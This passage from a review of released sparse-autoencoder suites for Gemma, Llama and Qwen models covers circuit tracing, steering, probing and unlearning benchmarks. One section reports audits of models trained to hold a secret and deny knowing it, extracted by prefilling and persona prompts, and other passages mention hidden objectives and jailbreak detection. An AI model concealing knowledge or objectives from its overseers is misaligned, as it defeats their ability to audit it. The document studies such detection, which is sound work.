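| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 76% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The "unknown" latents missed between a quarter and a half of the new songs, so they would make poor hallucination detectors on their own. The attention result did not hold for the top "unknown" latent of the 9B model. The second-best latent passed nine of ten tests, but having several latents to choose from makes a success easier to find.

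Recognising a name is different from being unsure of an answer, so "Do I Know This Entity?" also searched chat models for latents that differ between correct and incorrect answers. Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the instruction-tuned 2B model, so the paper used one by Joseph Bloom for layer 13 of its predecessor, Gemma 2B. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the best latent in this SAE ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the latent activates on statements saying, for example, that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Gemma Scope's SAEs for three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model contained similar latents.

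*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) compares four classes of text using one Gemma Scope 2 SAE, which has 16,384 latents at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The paper selects latents that have a higher average activation on one class than on the other three and fire on at least 5% of that class's examples, then plots the two best for each class. Even if the classes did not differ, about a quarter of the latents, or around 4,000, would have their highest average on any given class before the 5% rule was applied. The paper calls the result an in-sample exploration and reports no significance tests. The selected latents are candidates for a study like Ferrando and colleagues', with separate test data and interventions.

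### Tracing a circuit with released transcoders

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) complained in *circuit-tracer* that the tools for finding, displaying and checking circuits were complex and scattered across several libraries. Their own library combines these tasks and works with pretrained transcoders, including Gemma Scope's set for Gemma 2 2B, so users don't have to train their own. According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows.

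The library produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of a prompt and the active latents contributed to one prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the library builds the graph.

The library first runs the model on the prompt with a transcoder in place of each MLP. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the library adds an error term at every layer and token, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. With these terms, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

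The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t shows the direct effect of s on t, meaning the part that does not pass through any other node. For single-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the effect of one latent on another as

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

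Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is its decoder direction and eₜ is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J describes how the layers in between carry a small change from s to t when attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed at their values on this prompt. Freezing these values makes everything between the two latents linear, so the effects on a target add up.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A simple graph for this prompt, with invented numbers and no bias terms, might have the following direct effects.

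| Source | Target | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | Latent for Texas | 6 |
| Error terms | Latent for Texas | 2 |
| Latent for Texas | Output "Austin" | 4 |
| Latent for capital cities | Output "Austin" | 2 |
| Token "Dallas" | Output "Austin" | 1 |
| Error terms | Output "Austin" | 1 |

The Texas latent has an activation of 6 + 2 = 8, and its weight on "Austin" is 0.5, which gives the effect of 4. The output's score is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. "Dallas" contributes only 1 of this directly, but it also supplied 6/8 of the Texas latent's activation, so its total influence is

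1 + (6/8) × 4 = 4

or half the score. The same calculation gives the error terms 1 + (2/8) × 4 = 2, or a quarter of the score, which the graph leaves unexplained. A researcher would conclude that the model works out the state before the capital and does not simply associate Dallas with Austin.

Real graphs are much larger. In a model with 26 layers and about 50 active latents per transcoder and token, a ten-token prompt has around 13,000 active latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory and the rest are unlikely to matter. The library then calculates each node's total influence on the output, much as in the example, and removes the weakest nodes and edges. The researcher reads the dashboards of the remaining latents and groups those with similar meanings, such as all latents related to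 Texas.

The last step is to test the graph by intervening on the model. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* can build and display the graph, then let users set latents to any value and see how the model's output changes. In the example, setting the Texas latent to zero should lower the score of "Austin" by 4, and replacing the Texas latents with latents for California should make the model answer "Sacramento". Without such a test, the graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because it depends on the transcoders and on the frozen attention patterns.

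Circuit tracing needs a transcoder at every layer. If a layer lacks one, its entire MLP output goes into the error term and its latents are missing from the graph. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that version 0.2.0 of the library added support for cross-layer transcoders as well.

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, which is a serious limitation for some questions. A graph can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Ferrando and colleagues' entity latents work partly by changing where heads attend. An attribution graph would miss that part of the mechanism, although an intervention with the patterns unfrozen could reveal it.

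Reading the graphs also takes a lot of human work. Anthropic published some graphs that its own team had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the latents, and tests this on 15 reference graphs from Hanna and colleagues. The method ignores each latent's layer and position and the effects between latents, and unlike many human researchers, it doesn't work backwards from the output. The paper describes this grouping as naive but the annotations as useful. The study covers one model and one set of transcoders.

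*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural differences between correct and faulty steps. A classifier can use the overall structure of the graph, so researchers don't need to understand every latent. However, this approach explains less, and the paper acknowledges that it does not observe the reasoning circuits directly but assumes that they leave detectable traces.

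Released transcoders don't suit every project. For the vision-language study above, the team trained its own transcoders for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B on a dataset chosen for the purpose, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuits.

Attribution graphs also explain only one prompt at a time, because J changes with the prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to describe latents from the model's weights instead. It scores the latents of the canonical residual-stream SAE at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B on three measures of how coherent their meanings are. The scores show no gap between coherent and incoherent latents, so the paper sets its cutoff at a chosen percentile. A count of "interpretable" latents in this SAE would therefore depend heavily on the cutoff.

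### The geometry of a dictionary

Each decoder direction in a dictionary can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues, mostly at MIT, asked whether the arrangement of these points reflects how concepts are related. They looked for structure at three scales, which they call atoms, brains and galaxies.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms. If one fixed direction turns a country into its capital, then "Vienna" minus "Austria" should roughly equal "Bern" minus "Switzerland". They subtracted pairs of decoder directions in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and grouped similar differences together, but "found mostly noise".

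To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations for pairs of words. The candidate parallelograms were badly distorted there too, in part because a prominent direction in the activations reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern". The parallelograms became much clearer when the researchers removed such distractions using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. But this result is about the model's activations. The abstract's claim that the universe of SAE concepts contains these "crystals" goes beyond what the search of the dictionaries showed.

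The "brain" scale gave stronger results. Li and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, divided each into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of latents fired in the same block. They then grouped the latents into "lobes" using only these counts, not the decoder directions.

The result depends on how one measures whether two latents tend to fire together. Li and colleagues tried five measures, of which the phi coefficient matched the geometry best:

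φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓ n₀ₓ nₓ₁ nₓ₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, n₀₀ the number in which neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. The terms under the root are the totals for each latent. Suppose two latents fire in two blocks each out of 100, but never in the same one. The share of blocks in which both fire or neither does is 0.96, because neither fires in 96 blocks. The phi coefficient is −0.02, which correctly indicates no association.

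Dividing the latents into two lobes separated those active on code and mathematics from those active on English text. Dividing them into three also split the English group into latents active on short messages and dialogue and latents active on long scientific papers. The lobes also occupied different regions of the space of decoder directions. A classifier predicted a latent's lobe from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. Agreement between the lobes and groups based on direction alone was 954 standard deviations above chance.

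Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are not a statistical fluke, and their figures make this hard to dispute. However, the number of standard deviations measures how certain the link is, not how strong it is, and with 16,384 latents even a weak link can be certain. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because an activation along one latent's direction tends to raise the inputs of latents with similar directions. Neighbours would therefore fire together to some degree in most SAEs. Comparing against an SAE trained on a model with random weights would be a harder test of whether the lobes reflect something the model has learned.

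"The Geometry of Concepts" compared the whole cloud of SAE feature vectors, which it calls the "galaxy" scale, with a cloud that spreads equally in all directions. The real cloud spread much more in some directions than in others. Ranked from largest to smallest, the spreads followed a power law that was steepest in the middle layers. This comparison needed SAEs from several layers, whereas finding the "lobes", regions of features that tend to activate together, needed an SAE from only one.

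These analyses treat each latent as a separate concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions this for concepts that form a curve or surface in activation space, as the days of the week might form a circle. The paper finds that SAEs represent such a shape with many latents rather than as one unit. Each latent covers a small part, and some are partly redundant. If so, the gaps and clusters in a dictionary could partly reflect how the SAE divided up a continuous shape. The paper recommends analysing groups of latents together, as Li and colleagues did with their lobes, although their groups are based on shared topics rather than shapes.

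### Auditing a model that keeps a secret

In an audit, the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it, so that they could measure how often each method revealed the fact. Three of the paper's seven authors also worked on Gemma Scope.

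Researchers built three kinds of model. Two are based on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. One of these gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The other answers as though the user is female (or male, in a second version) but denies knowing the user's gender. The third kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction encoded in Base64, which represents text as letters and digits, and refuses to decode it for the user.

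A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It had to guess the secret from a prompt, the reply and the output of one method, and was told what kind of secret to expect. It chose between two answers for gender, and had one guess for the word and five for the encoded instruction.

Cywiński and colleagues used an SAE at only one layer in each audit. They used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 32 for the secret word and layer 23 for gender, and Goodfire's SAE at layer 50 of the Llama model. With Gemma Scope, they could choose the layer that worked best. For Llama, only layer 50 had a public SAE, and because they applied every method based on internal activations to the same layer, they also had to use layer 50 for the methods that need no SAE.

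The auditor cannot look at every active latent, so they ranked latents by

score = average activation × log(1 / share of all tokens on which the latent fires)

The researchers read the latents' activations at positions where the secret was likely to matter, such as the words "I" and "my" in the user's question for the gender model. They scored each latent by multiplying its average activation by the negative natural logarithm of the fraction of tokens it fires on, which keeps very frequent latents from crowding the top of the list. A latent with an average activation of 20 that fires on half of all tokens scores 13.9, while one with an average activation of 5 that fires on one token in a thousand scores 34.5. The auditor then received either the latents' labels or the tokens closest to their decoder directions.

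On ordinary prompts, this information clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. In the study's best control, the auditor got the same kind of information from the original model, which hadn't learned the secret. That didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, so the improvement came from what the model had learned, not from hints in the prompt. The exception was the encoded instruction, because the original Llama model can already read some Base64.

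On direct questions about the secret, where the models often refuse, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | What the auditor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The model's continuation of a reply that starts to reveal the secret | Over 90% for the gender and the encoded instruction; largely ineffective for the word |
| User persona | The model's continuation of a message in which the user starts to state the secret | Over 90% for the gender and the encoded instruction; largely ineffective for the word |
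| SAE | Labels of the top latents, or tokens close to their directions | Better than the reply alone, except for the word; below prefilling |
| Logit lens | The next tokens that a middle layer already favours | Better than the reply alone, except for the word; below prefilling |
| Noise in the activations | Replies generated with noise added at one layer | Little or no improvement |
| Many-shot prompting | A reply after many examples of an assistant revealing secrets | Little or no improvement |

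The SAEs helped, but two methods that need no access to the model's activations did better. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without activating any representation of the secret, leaving nothing for an SAE to find. The SAE also had no clear advantage over the logit lens, which requires no training. The logit lens's tokens were more useful to the auditor than the SAE's latent labels, which were broader and varied in quality.

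The reliability of prefilling depended on the wording. The team tried ten openings on the gender model, and success on the validation questions ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. Guessing would give 50%, and four of the ten openings scored 51.1% or less. The team used their knowledge of the answer to pick the best opening and to choose layers and positions for the SAEs. An auditor with an unfamiliar model could not do either.

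SAEs and the logit lens looked more effective in an earlier draft of the study. For that draft, the team had trained the gender and secret-word models only on conversations related to the secret, which left traces of it throughout the models' activations. After the team mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the activation-based methods became less effective. Auditing results from narrowly trained models may therefore overstate how well the methods work on models whose secrets arise in normal training.

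SAEs have done well in a different kind of audit. Li and colleagues recount a game in which separate teams had to find the hidden objective of a specially trained model. One team examined latents that fired when the model showed potentially concerning behaviour, searched the training data for examples that activated the same latents, and quickly identified the objective. The latents let the team search a large dataset, which prefilling can't do.

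Auditors often see latents only through their labels, so it matters whether the labels still apply when the text changes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this by varying the language, script and wording of the input, and is the broadest use of the suites among these studies. It uses a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 16,384 latents at each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers. It repeats the main analysis on Gemma 3 1B (26 layers) and 12B (48 layers) and, with Llama Scope, on Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), for a total of 168 layers.

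The general pattern was the same in all four models and did not depend on the SAEs' width or sparsity. It also held whether the study summarised a passage by the latents on its last token or by their mean over all tokens, although only the last-token latents separated the conditions cleanly from their baselines. The group could not practically have run such extensive checks if it had needed to train the SAEs itself.

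### The releasers' list of open problems

In the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues listed 25 open problems that they hoped the suite would help solve. The studies above are relevant to about a third of them.

Researchers have used the suites to study what fine-tuning does to a model's internals. Ferrando and colleagues found that directions from base-model SAEs control refusals in the chat model, which supports the view that fine-tuning often repurposes existing mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies the same question with Gemma Scope 2.

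| Open problem | Work on it | State |
|---|---|---|
| Structure among latents, including large groups with a shared role | Li and colleagues | Partly answered: lobes at one layer of one model |
| Circuit tracing in larger models | Hanna and colleagues | Practical for small models with complete transcoder sets |
| Circuits that hold for any input | *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* | Taken up for single latents |
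| What fine-tuning changes | Ferrando and colleagues; *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | Partly answered for refusals about unknown entities |
| What happens during chain of thought | *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | Taken up; tests individual steps |
| How SAEs can capture circular features | *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | Diagnosed but not solved |
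| Features spread over several layers | Google DeepMind's crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders | New designs available; CLTs only for the smallest Gemma 3 models |
| Robustness of claims about what latents mean | *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Taken up across four models |

These studies do not address several questions that Lieberum and colleagues raised. They asked which algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition, whether learning from examples in the prompt is real learning or only activates existing circuits, and whether models spread single attention features over several heads. They also asked whether SAEs can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) or help find new ones, and called for comparisons with "fair baselines". Cywiński and colleagues made such a comparison for auditing, and prefilling worked better than the SAEs.

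Answering the question about attention heads would require SAEs that the main studies did not use. Ferrando et al., Li et al. and Cywiński et al. worked with the residual stream, and circuit-tracer works with transcoders. Of the 408 SAEs that cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 272 are for attention or MLP outputs, and none of these four projects relied on them.

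## Do released dictionaries beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Several groups have run the comparisons with "fair baselines" that Lieberum and colleagues asked for, mostly using Gemma Scope. Simpler methods usually performed better when researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to steer, detect or remove. In later studies, researchers closed part of the gap in steering by choosing latents more carefully.

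### Steering: latents against prompts and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making Gemma 2 include a given concept in its replies. They used 500 concepts each for layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B one. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each came with a latent that supposedly represented it.

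Most of the competing methods need examples. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 replies that contain it, and Gemma itself supplied 72 ordinary replies. The difference-of-means method runs Gemma on both sets and calculates

w = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

Steering then adds a multiple of w to the residual stream. The SAE method differs mainly in using the latent's decoder direction instead of w. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make replies that contain it more likely. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune the model by training only a small number of extra parameters. For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it in front of the user's request.

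Each method answered ten requests per concept. For the steering methods, five of these served to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other five to measure the result. A judge model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the request (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Steering so hard that the text becomes nonsense therefore scores zero.

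AxBench also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. It scored each method by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
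| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A latent chosen by its label had an AUC of 0.695 as a detector, worse than the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. Choosing the latent with the training examples instead raised the AUC to 0.917, so many of the labels must have been misleading. But the latents chosen this way were no better at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the latents.

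The difference of means beat the labelled latents in 59% of comparisons (counting ties as half), but only 52% at layer 31 of the 9B model. Prompting beat the latents in 94.5%. The latents were therefore not far behind other simple directions, but both were far behind prompting and fine-tuning.

Prompting had an advantage here because Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions, and an instruction to mention a topic is easy to follow. Steering might do better when a model can't produce a behaviour on request or when a user tries to persuade it to ignore its instructions, but AxBench doesn't test either case.

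An SAE needs no examples of the concept, but this saves very little money. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, or under one cent for all 144.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents activate on a concept in the text but do little to make the model write about it. To separate these from latents that do affect the output, they used the logit lens, which lists the tokens a latent's decoder direction would favour if it went straight to the model's output, and kept the top 20 tokens for each latent.

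A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score requires one run of the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up strongly. Arad and colleagues then look for the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

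output score ≈ (1 − r/V) · p

The full formula subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. Any token with a noticeable probability ranks near the top, so in practice the output score is close to p.

For example, a latent for "hair" at layer 22 had an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A latent at layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.822 but an output score of only 0.000005. It had no useful effect at a moderate strength, and at a high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

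Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores appeared mostly in the first half of the layers, and high output scores appeared mostly in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those tokens. AxBench is a better test because it uses a separate judge.

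| Method on the 9B model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

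Arad and colleagues attribute a two- to threefold improvement to selecting better latents. But the SAE scores had already risen in the rerun before any latents were filtered, perhaps because the requests differed or the judge was inconsistent. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for 0.247 of the total gain of 0.330, and the filter for the other 0.083. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the gain. They also report that the filtered latents reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that percentage is relative to LoRA. Relative to ReFT-r1, which scored higher, it is 87%.

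The baseline scores in the table are copied from AxBench and cover all the concepts, while the filtered SAE scores cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter. A concept such as "hair", which corresponds to a few specific words, may be easy for every method. A fair comparison would require rerunning prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the same reduced set. The filter doesn't find a better latent for a concept that fails, so it doesn't help a user who needs that concept.

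Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) put more of the blame on Neuronpedia's labels. They made new labels from the tags users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it fired on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in other posts. They used only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They did this for 11 forums and two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

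On several forums, the newly labelled latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made a modest difference. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents using their Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. These results support AxBench's original finding but suggest that labels were a major cause of it.

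Here too, the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting did better with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, possibly because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might also have done better with them. But simpler labels are unlikely to fully explain the latents' improvement, because the latents nearly matched prompting on the score for including the concept, which they had not done with Neuronpedia's labels.

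Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend using latents to control a model in production. They call steering "controlled damage" and consider it most useful for checking whether a label describes what a latent does.

Other studies from 2026 also found that the choice of latent matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of ranking latents by how closely their activations track a behaviour and steering with the top few. This was not consistently the best choice across the methods and tasks tested. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so using only the top few can leave out useful ones. The paper connects this to feature splitting.

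*Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how far a latent must be turned up before it has the intended effect. In a 9B model, 2.7% of the selected latents at layer 20 needed more than the highest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Late layers may therefore contain many latents that promote particular words, as Arad and colleagues found, but also many that are hard to steer with.

### Detecting concepts with little or faulty data

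For detecting a concept, the simpler alternative to an SAE latent is a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which an SAE might help. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about the input that the activation lacks. A sufficiently flexible classifier with unlimited data would therefore do no better with the latents than with the activation. But a probe trained on 3,584 activation entries with only 20 examples can easily fit an accidental pattern. A probe that uses only a few latents might avoid this if one of them already corresponds to the concept.

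Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline was on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. They used the activation at the last token of each text, taken from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with logistic regression on the activations themselves and four other standard classifiers.

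Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its validation score rather than comparing the best test scores, because a researcher doesn't know beforehand which method will do best on new data. They chose first from the five baselines and then from a larger set that included SAE probes. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The researcher would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the test result would fall from 0.90 to 0.88.

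With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs had no advantage in the four harder conditions either.

| Condition | Range tested | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
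| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks shows how a latent with an accurate label can fail. In English, one latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French texts its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it had learned something narrower than the concept. Removing apparently irrelevant latents from the probes recovered only a small part of the performance lost under distribution shift.

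Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But those baselines used only one token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to and takes a weighted average of their activations, the SAE probes' win rate dropped to 8.7%.

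Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Gemma Scope, width mattered little for probing, while SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. Someone building a detector may therefore prefer a less sparse SAE than someone trying to interpret the latents would. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

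The core results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. They don't rule out that SAEs capture the model's real features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a perfect list of those features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Harmful requests and DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including several of Gemma Scope's creators, published negative results on SAEs. They tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The detector had to work on jailbreaks it had not seen in training.

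The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety measures, with harmless ones from the instruction dataset Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a role. The team also made harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set used different sources, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of key words.

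An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, even on the shifted test set. A single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe with access to the full activations.

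Gemma Scope's SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because their training text contained no real conversations. Training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it helped about equally, so the team recommended fine-tuning as the easier option and later used it for Gemma Scope 2. However, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation was also significantly worse on the shifted set. This probe should have worked well if the SAE had preserved the relevant information and merely spread it over too many latents, so some of the information must have been in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Gemma may still have no single feature for harmful intent, and the probe trained on the original activations may succeed by combining many related features.

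Smith and colleagues decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and explore other areas, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models built to deceive. They considered the probing result insufficient on its own, but gave it more weight alongside the negative results on steering, probing and unlearning. They thought a major advance should have made successful applications easier to find. They also mentioned known defects such as feature absorption. They speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, but expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

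The same results also support using linear probes, a different interpretability method that takes little compute. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes handled such a complex concept, and they expect that developers could already use them to monitor models for unsafe behaviour.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain information, such as how to make a biological weapon, without harming its other abilities. Retraining the model without that information is too expensive, so most methods change its weights with further training. In 2024, Farrell and colleagues instead used an SAE to look for latents that fired often on texts about the dangerous subject, and held them at a fixed value whenever they fired. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this approach was less effective than existing methods.

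*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), by Muhamed and colleagues, attributes the poor result to the way Farrell and colleagues intervened. A latent for viruses might fire both on a request for help making a virus more infectious and on a question about flu vaccines, and a fixed rule changes the model's activations in both cases. Muhamed and colleagues instead make the intervention depend on context, so one suspicious latent firing on one token is not enough to trigger it. They call this method a dynamic guardrail and argue that SAEs can be effective for unlearning when used this way.

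To compete with methods that retrain the weights, a guardrail has to suppress as much dangerous knowledge and spare as much useful knowledge as they do. The protection also differs, because the knowledge remains in the weights and anyone who can download the model can run it without the guardrail. A company that serves the model only through its own website doesn't have this problem and could adjust the guardrail without retraining. Smith and colleagues also noted encouraging unlearning results with SAEs in diffusion models, which generate images.

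### Qwen-Scope's applications

In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen team proposes using SAEs throughout language model development, for steering, evaluation, data classification, data synthesis, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For most of these tasks, the researcher already knows the goal and has an obvious simpler method to compare SAEs with.

| Application | Role of the latents | A fair competitor |
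|---|---|---|
| Steering | Change the reply as the model writes it | A prompt, or a difference-of-means direction |
| Toxicity classification | Mark a text as toxic if selected latents fire | A linear probe trained on the same activations and labels |
| Safety data synthesis | Descriptions of latents suggest what new training examples should contain | The same number of examples from a language model asked for variety |
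| Benchmark redundancy | Show which test questions exercise the same latents | Similarity between text embeddings, or between models' results |
| Unwanted language switching | Provide a signal for fine-tuning the model to stay in one language | Fine-tuning on replies screened by a language detector |

The toxicity classifier is closest to the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues studied, where an SAE had little or no advantage over a probe. A rule based on a few latents may still be useful if a developer needs to inspect it or has very few labelled texts. The report examines how much data the method needs and whether latents found with English texts identify toxicity in other languages. The "living room" latent shows why the cross-language test is necessary, although a broad concept like toxicity may transfer better than one phrase.

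Benchmark redundancy is a different kind of problem because the developer doesn't know beforehand what two tests have in common. Latents could suggest what they share, in addition to providing a similarity score. Data synthesis may be similar if the latents reveal types of harmful request that the safety team had not thought of.

Alibaba's other suite, by He and colleagues, has a narrower practical test. They steered the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models towards or away from refusing requests, and used a random latent as a control. The control helps to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the activations would have the same effect, but it is a much easier baseline to beat than a prompt. They acknowledge that they steered only refusal.

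### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the negative results come from tasks where the researcher specifies the concept at the start, such as steering, probing and unlearning. In these tasks, an SAE has to compete with methods designed for that exact concept. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be most useful in tasks where the goal is to find the concept, and where methods that require knowing it in advance can't be used.

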